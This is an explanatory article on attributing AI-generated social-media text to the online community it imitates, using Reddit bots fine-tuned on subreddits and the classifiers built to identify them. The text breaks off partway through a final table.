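# Attributing synthetic social-media text to the online community it imitates

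## What can be attributed: a machine, a model, a community or an operator

Attributing synthetic text means finding out where text written by a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, came from. Organic text is written by people. Attribution is hard on social media, where posts are short and informal, and it becomes a different task when someone has adapted a model to write like one online community. Many of these communities are on Reddit, a discussion site made up of separate forums called subreddits, whose names begin with "r/". Each subreddit has a subject, volunteer moderators and usually some vocabulary of its own. On r/wallstreetbets, for instance, people swap stories about risky bets on shares.

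Here is an invented comment in the style of that forum:

> Sold my puts Friday, market rips Monday. Wife's boyfriend says try index funds. Anyway, all in on calls before earnings.

Puts and calls are contracts that gain value when a share price falls and rises, respectively. The wife's boyfriend is a standing joke among the members.

Four separate questions arise about this comment. Detection determines whether a person or a machine wrote it. If a machine did, generator attribution identifies its generator, which is the particular model that produced the text, or the family of models the generator belongs to. Community attribution identifies whose language the text imitates. Operator attribution identifies the person or organisation that had it made and posted.

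Anyone who has read r/wallstreetbets for a week could easily identify the community this comment resembles. They would still not know whether a machine wrote it, or which model and operator were involved, since a regular member may have typed it. A detection program might correctly mark the comment as synthetic without identifying the model, because the operator adapted the model in private. An investigator might then learn from a leak which model was used, and find that it is also used to write for nine other forums.

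Investigators of a real operation can identify the model and the imitated community without identifying the operator. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes at least 686 accounts on X that posed as conservative Americans and had posted more than 130,000 times. Stray text in the posts showed that a machine had written them, and that the operator had started with an OpenAI model and switched in June 2024 to Dolphin, a model with fewer restrictions on what it will write. Linvill and Warren suspected a domestic campaign but could not name the operator.

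In *From Texas to Tehran*, Murray and Linvill (2026) tied at least 62 accounts to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, although the profiles placed their owners in Texas, California, Scotland, Ireland and elsewhere. Attributing the accounts to the communities they imitated would have blamed the wrong people. The link to Iran does not establish whether a machine wrote any of the text. The fact-checking outlet PolitiFact quotes Linvill as saying that such campaigns "create social media accounts by hand" and work them into specific online communities, which is consistent with humans having written all of it.

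### Language models, fine-tuning and prompting

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of "So long and thanks for", after which "all" might have a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To produce text, the program draws a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the step. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Developers set the weights by having the model repeatedly predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and adjusting the weights after each error. The result is a base model, a general model not yet adapted to a particular use.

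Fine-tuning continues that training on a chosen body of text, such as a few hundred thousand posts from r/wallstreetbets. The weights shift so that the model predicts those posts better. For example, "calls" becomes more likely after "all in on". The model's sentence length, spelling, swearing and choice of subjects also move closer to those of the posts. The model keeps most of its general English because the new training starts from the old weights.

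Prompting is the other way to get an imitation. The user describes the text they want, perhaps with a few examples, and the model's weights don't change. *Handle with CARE* (2026) compares three prompts for simulating a subreddit's reaction to a news article. One contains only the article and a request for a Reddit-style comment, one adds the subreddit's name, and one also adds the subreddit's official description and asks the model to reason about the community's values before it writes. In *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities* (2026), Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues prompted models either to predict a comment or to fill in a masked one. The same model can be prompted to imitate different forums, so its name gives no information about which community a text imitates.

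There is some evidence that the text itself can show which method the operator used. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) compared tweets by people with tweets by OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same topics, scoring each difference from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference. The prompted model used far too many emojis (0.92) and wrote tweets that were too long (0.60). Fine-tuning on no more than 2,000 tweets shrank those gaps to 0.05 and 0.08, but the model went from using too many hashtags to using too few.

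*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine openly available models on X, Bluesky and Reddit, with less clear results. Fine-tuning failed to make the output more human-like and sometimes made it easier to detect, while including examples of a user's style in the prompt helped a little. The disagreement between the two studies may be due to their different tasks. Dawkins and colleagues wanted a plausible tweet on a given topic, whereas Pagan and colleagues wanted a one-sentence reply in the manner of a particular user, mostly from small models. A natural-sounding post is therefore weak evidence of fine-tuning, and fine-tuning does not necessarily link a post to a particular community. Dawkins and colleagues, for example, trained on tweets about random topics, so their models sound like Twitter in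 general.

### How a classifier learns

Most attribution relies on a text classifier, a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) list authorship attribution among the standard uses of classification, along with spam filtering and language identification. The classifier learns from a training set of correctly labeled texts. For community attribution, that might be several hundred synthetic comments per subreddit, each labeled with the subreddit's name.

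The classifier turns every comment into features, which are numbers that describe it. A feature can be a simple count of the word "puts" or one of the hundreds of values that a neural network computes from the whole comment. During training, the classifier adjusts how much each feature counts for or against each class so that its answers fit the labels as closely as possible. "Puts", for example, ends up counting heavily towards r/wallstreetbets. The researchers then test the classifier on labelled texts they held back. For each text it returns a probability for every class, and the answer is normally the class with the highest probability. The answer can never be a community that was absent from the training set.

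### The three-step scheme

Diwan, Chakraborty and Shafiq (2021), in *Fingerprinting Fine-tuned Language Models in the Wild*, divided the problem into three steps: separating organic from synthetic text (P1), identifying the pre-trained base model behind a synthetic text (P2), and identifying the fine-tuned model (P3). They argued that P3 is by far the hardest because the number of candidates has no natural limit. The earlier studies of P2 that they cite chose among four, five and eight base models, but anyone can fine-tune any of those on any text with any settings. Their version of P3 can be done without the training text or the prompts, but it requires sample output from every candidate model, which an investigator facing an unknown operator will often lack.

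P3 identifies a model. In the data that Diwan and colleagues used, identifying the model also identified a community, because each of the 108 Reddit bots was a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on posts from a single subreddit.

That correspondence is a property of the bots and can fail in both directions. *RedditPersona* (Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned one model on ten communities together and told it in the prompt which one to write for. A perfect answer to P3 would therefore still leave ten possible communities. Conversely, two operators might each fine-tune GPT-2 on r/wallstreetbets with slightly different settings, producing sister models, which share a base or training data and have only small differences. Under P3, the classifier would have to tell them apart, which may be impossible from a short comment, even though the community is the same for both and may be easy to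 name.

Other divisions of the field also leave out the community. *A Survey of AI-generated Text Forensic Systems* (Kumarage, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes detection, attribution to a model, and characterisation, which groups texts by the intent behind them. Intent may offer clues to who the operator is, but it does not identify them.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose three models, each fine-tuned on a different subreddit, produce 100 comments in total, and a classifier assigns each comment to one of the three subreddits. The counts in this table are invented.

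| True source | Assigned to r/wallstreetbets | Assigned to r/personalfinance | Assigned to r/askscience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/wallstreetbets | 54 | 6 | 0 | 60 |
| r/personalfinance | 15 | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| r/askscience | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 72 | 24 | 4 | 100 |

Recall is the share of a class's texts that the classifier finds, calculated along a row. It is 54 out of 60, or 90%, for r/wallstreetbets and 4 out of 10, or 40%, for r/askscience. Precision is the share of texts assigned to a class that belong to it, calculated down a column. It is 54 out of 72, or 75%, for r/wallstreetbets and 4 out of 4, or 100%, for r/askscience.

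Anyone blaming a community should look at precision first. Unlike recall, precision depends on the mix of texts, and real forums don't have the equal class sizes that test sets usually have. If r/wallstreetbets had supplied 6 comments instead of 60 and the classifier had behaved as before, it would have found about five of them and still wrongly attributed 18 texts from the other two sources to the subreddit. Precision would have fallen from 75% to about 23%.

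Researchers average results across classes in one of two ways. A macro average is the mean of the scores for each class, so the small class counts as much as the large one. Here macro recall is 60% and macro precision is about 79%. A micro average pools all the decisions first. The classifier got 73 of 100 right, so micro precision and micro recall are both 73%. These two are always equal when the classifier gives exactly one answer for every text. Some papers combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. Ghaffari and colleagues report that a simple word-frequency classifier, applied to the output of their ten-community model, recovered the intended community with an F1 of 0.262, or 2.6 times chance. Although the generator was known for certain in that test, the classifier mostly failed to identify the community. A stronger classifier might do better.

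Top-k accuracy counts a text as correct if its true source is among the classifier's k best guesses. Suppose the classifier gives the invented comment a probability of 45% for r/personalfinance, 40% for r/wallstreetbets and 15% for r/askscience, and the true source is r/wallstreetbets. The comment fails at top-1 but passes at top-2. This measure suits an investigator who wants a shortlist, but it needs to be compared with chance. With 108 candidates, ten random guesses include the right one about 9% of the time.

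The narrow margin between 45% and 40% is also a reason for the classifier to abstain, or give no answer. Diwan and colleagues had their classifier abstain whenever the difference between the two highest probabilities, the "gap statistic", fell below a threshold. In the table's example, suppose the classifier withholds 30 answers, 20 of which would have been wrong. It then gets 63 of the remaining 70 right. Micro precision rises from 73% to 90%, but micro recall drops to 63% because comments left unanswered still count as missed.

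All of these figures assume a closed-set test, in which the true source is always among the candidates. Generator attribution is now very accurate in such tests. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.7% accuracy in telling apart five model families, GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama, on texts of roughly 90 to 220 words. (The invented comment has 20.) The test texts were of the same kinds, and from the same model versions, as the training texts. Accuracy fell under distribution shift, when the test texts differed from the training texts. It was 98.0% on new kinds of text, such as patents, 84.3% on text from newer versions of the models, and 74.3% when both changed.

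In an open-set test, as in any real investigation, the true source may be missing from the list of candidates. When it is missing, a classifier that cannot abstain will always name the wrong source. Ko and colleagues trained a version of their system only on GPT, Claude and Gemini, then gave it texts by Kimi-K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It attributed 85.2% of them to Claude. They interpret this as a measure of resemblance, which may be informative, but it is the wrong answer to which model wrote the texts.

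It would be sensible to abstain when none of the three candidates explains a text better than an unadapted model does. This was the case for 68.2% of texts from Falcon3 and 74.6% from Granite 3.0, two older outside models. For Kimi-K2.6 and six other recent models, it was the case for at most 0.4%, so this rule would have attributed nearly all of their texts to a wrong candidate.

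## How 108 Reddit bots took on the language of their subreddits

A Reddit user called disumbrationist built the 108 bots that Diwan and colleagues studied for r/SubSimulatorGPT2, a subreddit where bots write the posts and reply to one another, and asked people to discuss the results elsewhere. The subreddit was modeled on r/SubredditSimulator, an older forum whose bots used Markov chains, which choose each word based only on the previous few. The new bots used GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Diwan and colleagues collected 401,214 of their comments from June 2019 to January 2020, about 3,700 per bot.

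The bots' maker, disumbrationist, described the method in *What is this?*, the only post on the forum written by a person. For each subreddit, disumbrationist downloaded up to about 500,000 comments, along with the submissions (the posts that open threads). Diwan and colleagues give 500,000 posts and comments for every bot, but the maker's figure is a maximum, so bots for quiet subreddits may have had less. disumbrationist put the text from each subreddit into one file, usually of 80 to 120 MB, and added labels to mark where each comment began and ended, whether it answered the submission or another comment, and which one it answered. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on each file produced a separate model for each subreddit.

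The maker's program started a thread by giving one of these models the label for a submission and letting it continue. To get a comment, the program supplied the submission followed by the label for a comment, and for a reply it also supplied the parent comment. A single subreddit's model wrote everything in about three quarters of the threads. In most of the rest, the "mixed" threads, the program chose a new subreddit at random for each comment.

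Diwan and colleagues call the model "GPT2 small (345 MB)", but both the size name and the unit are wrong. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) lists four sizes of GPT-2, and the second smallest has 345 million parameters, or weights. OpenAI later said on *gpt-2*, the page that accompanies the code, that its original parameter counts were wrong and that the "345M" model is the one it calls medium. Hugging Face's model card, *GPT-2 Medium*, gives the count as 355 million. At four bytes each, these parameters take up 1.42 GB, which matches the weights file in Hugging Face's *gpt2-medium*. Someone rebuilding the bots from the paper's description would probably download GPT-2 small, which has about a third as many parameters.

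### How next-word training transfers a community's language

Radford and colleagues write the probability of a text as a product, with one factor for each token (a word or piece of a word):

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", so the last factor is the probability of the final token given all the earlier ones. Training raises these probabilities for the texts in the training file. The usual measure of error on a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the right token. This error is 0 when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks.

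Suppose a comment in the r/wallstreetbets file contains "not going to buy any puts", and the base model gives "puts" a probability of 0.001 at that point. The error is 6.9, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. The probabilities of all possible next words must add up to 1, so raising the probability of "puts" lowers that of words like "food" and "clothes". A later comment may have "stock" in the same place, which lowers the probability of "puts" a little. Over many comments, these adjustments tend to balance when the model's probability for a word matches how often the word appears there in the file. If "puts" appears there one time in five, its probability moves towards 0.2 and the error falls towards 1.6. The model learns the forum's vocabulary this way, without anyone having to list it.

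The same procedure teaches the model how long comments should be, because the maker's labels mark where each comment ends. The model predicts the end label just as it predicts a word. If that label has a 5% chance of coming after each word, comments average 20 words, and if the chance is 2%, they average 50. A real model's chance of stopping varies with what it has just written, but fine-tuning on a forum of one-line jokes will still make the end label likely early in a comment. The maker had noticed that comments answering a submission often differ in length and style from other replies, and labelled them separately so that the model could learn the difference.

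A bot's comment takes on a topic because each word depends on the earlier ones. Once "puts" has appeared, "volatility" and "earnings" become more likely, and each of those makes further market words more likely. Diwan and colleagues reproduce a comment from the r/wallstreetbets bot that complains about volatility and ends, "I'm not going to buy any puts for the next week." In a thread that the bot opened itself, the submission sets a typical subject before the first comment.

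Examples in Engadget's *This AI-powered subreddit has been simulating the real thing for years* (2019) suggest that the bots kept their subreddits' language even when the subject was outside their usual topics. In a mixed thread, the r/adviceanimals bot had posted about cutting warehouse workers' Christmas bonuses. The r/atheism bot answered with a rant against Trump, and the r/boardgames bot wrote that it might have to pass "even if it's a good game". The r/Mexico bot replied in Spanish, although its base model, GPT-2, was trained on English. The journalist hand-picked these comments, so they don't show how often the bots replied this way.

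A more recent paper, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), offers an explanation. It compares a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text, before and after training on a narrow subject. Although the test texts were random web pages unrelated to that subject, the average difference over the first five tokens pointed to it. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the difference translated into words such as "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers amplified it, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista with investment tips. Training on one subject had tilted the model towards that subject whatever the input was.

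This may be why the board-game bot treated a labour dispute as a game. The comparison is limited, though, because the 33 models in those experiments were trained on very uniform material, and mixing in unrelated text removed most of the effect. A bot trained on a forum with a wide range of subjects, such as r/askreddit, would presumably show a weaker effect than one trained on r/wallstreetbets.

### How closely the bots matched their subreddits

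Diwan and colleagues sampled 1,000 synthetic and 1,000 organic comments for each of the 108 subreddits. The organic comments came from the same months as the bots' posts, so most were probably newer than the comments the bots had trained on. Copying from the training file is therefore unlikely to explain much of the match between the synthetic and organic comments.

Each feature had 108 pairs of numbers, such as the average length of the r/askmen bot's comments and the average length of real comments on r/askmen. Pearson's correlation measured the agreement between them. It is 1 when the pairs lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship. The correlation was above 0.83 for all four length features: the average number of words per comment, the average number of sentences, and how much each varied within a subreddit. It was 0.76 for vocabulary size, the number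 of different words used, and 0.84 for readability.

A high correlation does not mean that the synthetic and organic numbers are equal. If every bot wrote comments exactly twice as long as its subreddit's, the correlation would still be 1. Readability is a case in point. The Flesch-Kincaid formula that Diwan and colleagues used converts sentence length and syllables per word into an American school grade:

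grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Organic comments had an average reading grade level of 11.5, roughly the end of high school, while synthetic ones averaged 16.8. If word length were the same, that gap would mean about 14 extra words per sentence, which could come from missing full stops as easily as from complicated prose. The bots also used fewer different words than people did. A detector could use both differences to tell synthetic text from organic text in general. Community attribution depends on the differences between subreddits, which the bots largely reproduced. Bots trained on hard-to-read subreddits tended to write harder-to-read comments than the other bots.

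Diwan and colleagues also scored the synthetic comments with four measures from machine translation, which count the words or characters they share with the organic comments. The averages ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. The researchers take this as evidence of coherence, but a comment made of a forum's stock phrases could score well without making sense.

### Why the bots' vocabularies overlap

Vocabulary size doesn't show whether a bot uses the same words as its subreddit. For that, Diwan and colleagues used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two vocabularies share divided by the number of different words in both together. It runs from 0, for no words in common, to 1, for identical vocabularies. Here is an invented example with five words in each vocabulary:

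| | r/wallstreetbets | r/askscience |
|---|---|---|
| Organic | the, buy, puts, calls, yolo | the, light, energy, photon, mass |
| Synthetic | the, buy, puts, calls, people | the, light, energy, photon, people |

The two organic vocabularies contain nine different words between them and share only "the", so their similarity is 1/9, or 0.11. The two synthetic ones share "the" and "people" out of eight, which gives 2/8, or 0.25. r/wallstreetbets and its own bot share four words out of six, which gives 4/6, or 0.67.

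The real data had the same pattern. Each bot's vocabulary overlapped far more with its own subreddit's than with those of other subreddits. The bots' vocabularies also overlapped with one another more than the subreddits' did. Diwan and colleagues conclude that synthetic vocabulary combines what the model learned in fine-tuning with what it had learned before, which all 108 bots shared. In the example, "people" represents this shared vocabulary.

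The quantities of text make this plausible. Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 40 GB of text from about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to, about 400 times as much as in a typical file for one subreddit. There is also evidence that fine-tuning leaves much of the base model in place. *Matching Pairs* (2023) correctly traced eight of ten fine-tuned models to their base models.

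However, two other things would increase the overlap between bots. Their smaller vocabularies probably contain fewer rare words, and rare words separate forums most. The mixed threads also expose each community's bot to words from other communities. If the r/askscience bot answers a submission about puts, "puts" may end up in its vocabulary too. Adding 1,000 comments from an unadapted GPT-2 to the comparison would have helped show how much of the overlap came from the base model.

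### What the dataset cannot separate

Each label stands for both a model and a community, so a classifier may identify the community by recognising the model. A training run can give a model traits unrelated to its subreddit, such as a tendency to repeat a phrase. A classifier that relied on such a trait would label that model's comments correctly but might fail on another operator's model of the same subreddit. Testing for this requires at least two models per subreddit, so that a classifier trained on one can be tested on the other.

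On 12 January 2020, disumbrationist replaced the separate models with a single larger GPT-2 of 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on all the subreddits together, much as Ghaffari and colleagues later did with their ten communities. The title of the announcement, listed in the *‘GPT non-fiction’ directory*, mentions 22 new bots, which explains why disumbrationist's list has 130 bots and the paper has 108. Any comments in the dataset from after the switch came from one shared generator, although the paper describes 108 generators. These later comments could be used to test whether a classifier trained on the earlier ones still recognises the same communities when a different model writes the text.

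A few threads, which the maker called "hybrid", complicate the labels further because the program combined a subreddit's model with one fine-tuned on other writing, usually by a well-known author. The paper doesn't describe removing these threads from the dataset.

The threads are another confound. A bot's reply depends on the submission and the comment above it, so it takes on some of their subject. This makes the community harder to recognise in a mixed thread, where the topic may come from a different forum, but easier, possibly too easy, in a thread written by one subreddit's model. In such a thread, if the submission is about buying a used car, most of the comments will mention the car, and all of them have the same label.

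That matters because of how Diwan and colleagues divided the data. They used 800 comments per bot for training and 200 for testing. Their published code assigns comments by individual ID and doesn't mention keeping threads together. The maker reported posting a new thread every 20 to 30 minutes, a pace at which the dataset would average 20 to 35 comments per thread. In a 25-comment thread by one bot, for each comment in the test set, about five of the other 24 would be in the training set. The classifier could then get the test comment right by recognising the car. Keeping each thread wholly in either the training or the test set would prevent this.

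## Picking the right subreddit out of 108

Diwan and colleagues trained classifiers to identify a bot from a single comment, under some of the limits an investigator would face. The classifiers had sample comments from all 108 bots, each labelled with the correct subreddit, but no access to the bots' models, prompts or training text. The comments didn't need to be labelled by hand because every bot posted from its own account.

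Each bot supplied 800 comments for training, 100 for validation (which showed the researchers when to stop training) and 200 for testing. The totals across all 108 bots were 86,400, 10,800 and 21,600 comments. The researchers converted the text to lower case, replaced links with a standard tag and removed comments of five tokens or fewer. They also cut comments off after 75 tokens because their graphics card had only 11 GB of memory.

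Truncating the comments made the task harder. Comment length varies between subreddits and the bots had learned those differences, but after truncation an 80-token comment looks as long as a 300-token one. Removing the shortest comments made the task easier, since something like "lol same" could come from almost any subreddit.

With 108 candidates, chance is 0.9% for a single guess and 9.3% for ten.

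### Why some features work better than others

Diwan and colleagues tried several ways of turning a comment into numerical features, and several types of classifier for each. This table gives the classifier with the highest recall for each set of features, with scores as percentages. Every bot had the same number of test comments, so macro recall is also the share of comments that the classifier got right.

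| Features | Classifier | Macro precision | Macro recall | Top-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLTR word ranks | Support vector machine | 7.3 | 7.0 | 13.1 |
| Writeprints | Support vector machine | 19.3 | 16.3 | 44.8 |
| GloVe | Small neural network | 29.7 | 27.2 | 54.1 |
| GPT-2, pre-trained | Small neural network | 44.9 | 29.0 | 56.9 |
| RoBERTa, pre-trained | Small neural network | 44.0 | 34.8 | 62.5 |
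| GPT-2, fine-tuned | Convolutional network | 44.6 | 42.1 | 68.9 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | Convolutional network | 46.0 | 43.6 | 69.7 |

GLTR, a detection tool, uses a language model to calculate how probable each word in a comment was and where it ranked among all possible next words. Diwan and colleagues averaged the probabilities and counted how many words fell into each of ten bands, from rank 1 to ranks above 1,000. The counts help with detection because a language model tends to produce highly ranked words more often than people do. But they don't record the words themselves. If "puts" ranks 30th in one comment and "photon" ranks 30th in another, both add one to the same band. The 108 bots also shared a base model, so their rank counts looked much alike. Another classifier raised GLTR's top-10 accuracy to 23.7%, still the lowest of any feature set.

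Writeprints comes from research on identifying human authors. The version here had 220 features, including word and character counts, parts of speech, misspellings and some content words. Most of these are rates, which a short comment is too small a sample to measure. Suppose people on one forum use four commas per 100 words and people on another use five. In a 50-word comment, the expected counts are 2 and 2.5, which no classifier could reliably tell apart. The difference would be obvious in 100,000 words, where the expected counts are 4,000 and 5,000. The share of capital letters, another feature, would have been zero for every comment once the text was in lower case.

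GloVe replaces each word with 100 numbers, chosen so that words that occur in similar surroundings get similar numbers. "Stock" and "shares" end up close together, so a classifier that learns to link one with r/wallstreetbets can also link the other. But GloVe gives a word the same numbers in every context, so "calls" looks the same in a comment about options as in one about telephones.

A language model takes the surrounding words into account. Facebook trained RoBERTa, released in 2019, to fill in words hidden in a large collection of text. The model converts a comment into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents the whole comment. GPT-2 can produce embeddings too. Embeddings from the pre-trained versions of both models are suited to predicting words in general, and differences between subreddits are only part of what they encode.

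Diwan and colleagues therefore fine-tuned RoBERTa and GPT-2 as classifiers, separately from the fine-tuning that produced the bots. They added an output for each of the 108 subreddits and trained the models on the labelled comments, which adjusted the weights until comments from different bots tended to get different embeddings. They then passed the embeddings to a convolutional network, a neural network that detects patterns in small windows of its input.

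The convolutional network contributed little. With a plain output layer in its place, fine-tuned RoBERTa still reached a recall of 42.3%. Gaussian naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the 768 numbers as unrelated to one another, reached 41.5%, and its precision of 47.7% was slightly higher than the winner's. On the pre-trained embeddings, its recall was only 15.8%. Fine-tuning separated the subreddits so well that the choice of classifier usually mattered little. One exception was random forests, which combine many decision trees and had done best in an earlier study of eight base models, but reached a recall of only 36.8% here.

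The winning system picked the right subreddit for 44 of every 100 comments, about 47 times the rate expected by chance. For 30 of the 56 it got wrong, the true subreddit wasn't among its ten best guesses.

### Answering only when confident

An investigator may prefer a few reliable answers to many doubtful ones. To identify the reliable ones, Diwan and colleagues used the gap statistic, which is the difference between the two highest probabilities. The table shows three invented comments with a threshold of 0.20.

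| Comment | Highest probability | Second highest | Gap | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | r/wallstreetbets, 0.71 | r/askreddit, 0.05 | 0.66 | r/wallstreetbets |
| B | r/askwomen, 0.46 | r/askmen, 0.43 | 0.03 | None |
| C | r/science, 0.30 | r/conspiracy, 0.06 | 0.24 | r/science |

The classifier gives B's leading candidate a higher probability than C's, so a rule based on the highest probability alone would sooner attribute B than C. The gap statistic would put C first, because B's top two candidates have similar probabilities, while the rest of C's probability is spread thinly over more than a hundred subreddits.

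With a high enough threshold, micro precision rose to 87% and micro recall fell to 27%. Both have the number of right answers as their numerator, so dividing recall by precision gives the share of comments that the classifier answered:

0.27 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 0.31

Out of 100 comments, it answered about 31, getting 27 right and 4 wrong, and left 69 unanswered. If it had answered every comment, it would have got about 44 right and 56 wrong. The abstention threshold therefore removed 17 right answers and 52 wrong ones.

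Diwan and colleagues report a starting micro precision of 46%. That appears to be the macro figure, since without abstention micro precision equals micro recall, which was about 44%.

Macro precision, which counts every subreddit equally, rose less, to 81%, with a recall of 26%. It is lower than the 87% because the classifier was less often correct when it named subreddits it rarely chose, so the 87% is not a reliable guide when attributing text to one of them.

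The gap statistic also offers little protection in an open-set case. If a comment came from a bot trained on an investment forum outside the 108, the classifier might well give r/wallstreetbets a high probability and the other subreddits almost none, producing a wide gap for a wrong answer.

### More examples and fewer candidates

Diwan and colleagues varied the training set from 50 to 800 comments per bot and kept the test comments the same. Precision and recall levelled off at around 400, so collecting more comments from each bot would not have helped much. This is convenient for an investigator, who may never find 800 comments from one source, but it also means the remaining errors have some other cause.

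The number of candidates partly explains the errors. With only 10 subreddits, precision was 63.0% and recall was 61.7%. Recall fell by 18 points as the number of candidates grew about elevenfold, to 108. Reddit has far more subreddits than that. If another elevenfold increase, to about 1,200 candidates, lowered recall by another 18 points, recall would be around 25%. That is a guess from two data points, and recall would also depend on how similar the added subreddits were.

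The classifier's 38 errors on 100 comments are more surprising with only ten candidates. Many comments probably contain too little evidence of which subreddit they imitate. Diwan and colleagues reproduce one from the r/confession bot that begins "You need to tell her how you feel!" and continues with similar advice, which would fit in just as well on r/askmen. Their example from r/conspiracy, on the other hand, expresses doubt that "the elite" have the resources to control the global economy.

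Research on current models has also found that short texts are harder to attribute. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell apart eight model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. After paraphrasing the texts and removing their formatting and punctuation, the researchers got about 50% accuracy from complete responses but only 22% to 27% from 50 words. Chance accuracy was 12.5%.

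Diwan and colleagues also tried a method that seems closer to how the bots work. For each of five subreddits, they fine-tuned one BERT (Google's predecessor to RoBERTa) and one GPT-2 on that subreddit's synthetic comments. They ran every comment through all of these models and gave the word probabilities and ranks to another classifier. A comment by the r/wallstreetbets bot should have received the highest probabilities from the models trained on that bot's comments. However, precision and recall were only about 33%, where chance is 20%. Extending the method to 108 subreddits would have taken a lot of computation, so they dropped it.

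The idea may be better than this result suggests. Each model was trained on at most 800 comments of 75 tokens, or about 0.3 MB of text, while the bots were trained on files of 80 to 120 MB. The GLTR features also reduced each model's output to averages and counts. Ko and colleagues successfully use likelihoods to identify model families, and they subtract the likelihood under an unadapted model, which removes much of the effect of a text being easy to predict.

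### Which subreddits the classifier confuses

The paper includes maps of the embeddings for a selection of subreddits, but no table of which subreddits the classifier confused with each other. The maps were made with t-SNE, which reduces each embedding from 768 numbers to two while keeping similar comments close together as far as possible. On the maps of fine-tuned embeddings, r/wallstreetbets forms the most distinct cluster. Its comments were much less separate in the pre-trained embeddings, so the models learned to recognise that forum's language during fine-tuning.

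The clusters for r/science and r/askscience lie close together, which suggests that the classifier often confuses them. Those for r/socialism and r/conservative are far apart. Diwan and colleagues attribute this to a difference in topic, although both forums are about politics. The separation could equally come from the two sides' vocabulary. The distance is weak evidence because t-SNE preserves close neighbours much better than long distances.

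Organic text gives a better idea of which pairs of subreddits are hard to tell apart. Tran and Ostendorf (2016), in *Characterizing the Language of Online Communities and its Relation to Community Reception*, classified Reddit threads written by people. Their models most often confused r/politics with r/worldnews and r/askmen with r/askwomen. They recognised up to 97% of r/askscience threads, but r/science was not a separate candidate because the researchers had merged it with eight other subreddits into a single "other" class. The bots copied their subreddits' language closely enough that similar pairs would probably be hard to distinguish in synthetic text too.

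### Topic or style

The classifier might be recognising what the comments are about or how the bots write. Diwan and colleagues say their fine-tuned RoBERTa captures "topic-specific" patterns, but they did not test topic and style separately.

An operator who wants to influence a debate will have every account write about it. Suppose one bot imitates r/conservative and another r/askwomen, and both write about a new tax. A classifier that relied on style could still tell them apart, but one that relied on topic would probably assign both to whichever subreddit discusses taxes most.

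Tran and Ostendorf found evidence that style identifies a community better than topic does. They sorted threads into eight subreddits and the "other" class, for which chance accuracy was 11.1%, and tested on complete threads kept out of the training set. A topic model, which describes a text by the groups of related words in it, classified 71.1% of threads correctly, and a model of three-word sequences classified 68.9% correctly. When the researchers kept only 854 common words and replaced all others with their parts of speech, such as "plural noun", accuracy rose to 86.5%.

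This test measured topic as well as style. Tran and Ostendorf got the 854 words by adding each subreddit's 30 next most common words to a general list. The added words included "particle" and "planet" from r/askscience and "muscles" from r/fitness. They count "cardio" and "reps" as jargon and therefore as style, but both words also show that the topic is exercise. With parts of speech alone, accuracy was only 27.6%.

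Khalid and Srinivasan (2020), in *Style Matters! Investigating Linguistic Style in Online Communities*, were stricter, leaving out any feature that might reveal the topic, including words about money, religion or feelings. They used 262 features, such as readability, punctuation, pronouns and parts of speech. On nine forums about politics, travel and television, from Reddit, 4chan and a similar site called Voat, these features identified the right forum 96.1% of the time, compared with 93.5% for the words themselves. Differences between the three sites may have helped, but style worked as well on four sports subreddits with similar topics, where it scored 98.2% and words scored 98.7%.

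Even these features depend partly on topic. Past-tense verbs, for example, were among the most consistent features of r/travel, presumably because people there describe trips they have taken.

Both studies also used far more text than a single comment. Tran and Ostendorf's threads had at least 100 comments each, and Khalid and Srinivasan combined everything posted in a forum during a month. With texts that long, Khalid and Srinivasan reached an accuracy of 91.8% using parts of speech alone and 87.0% using six readability scores alone. Writeprints measures many of the same things, but it identified the subreddit for only 16.3% of comments of up to 75 tokens. Communities do have recognisable styles, but one comment rarely shows enough of a style to identify the community, whereas a single word such as "puts" can reveal the topic.

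There is also reason to suspect that RoBERTa in particular relies on topic. *The Topic Confusion Task* (Altakrori, Cheung and Fung, 2021) tests classifiers for this by switching topics between two groups of writers. It uses articles by twelve *Guardian* writers, six in each group. In training, the classifier sees only, say, politics articles from group 1 and only society articles from group 2. In testing, the topics are swapped. A classifier that had learned to associate politics with group 1 would then assign group 2's politics articles to writers in group 1.

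If the classifier picks another writer in the same group, it has failed to tell two styles apart, whereas if it picks a writer in the other group, the topic has probably misled it. In the table, "RoBERTa" means pre-trained embeddings with a classifier on top, similar to the pre-trained version that Diwan and colleagues used. All figures are percentages of articles.

| Features | Correct | Wrong, same group | Wrong, other group |
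|---|---|---|---|
| Style features and parts of speech | 79.6 | 8.4 | 12.1 |
| Word sequences | 62.5 | 7.9 | 29.6 |
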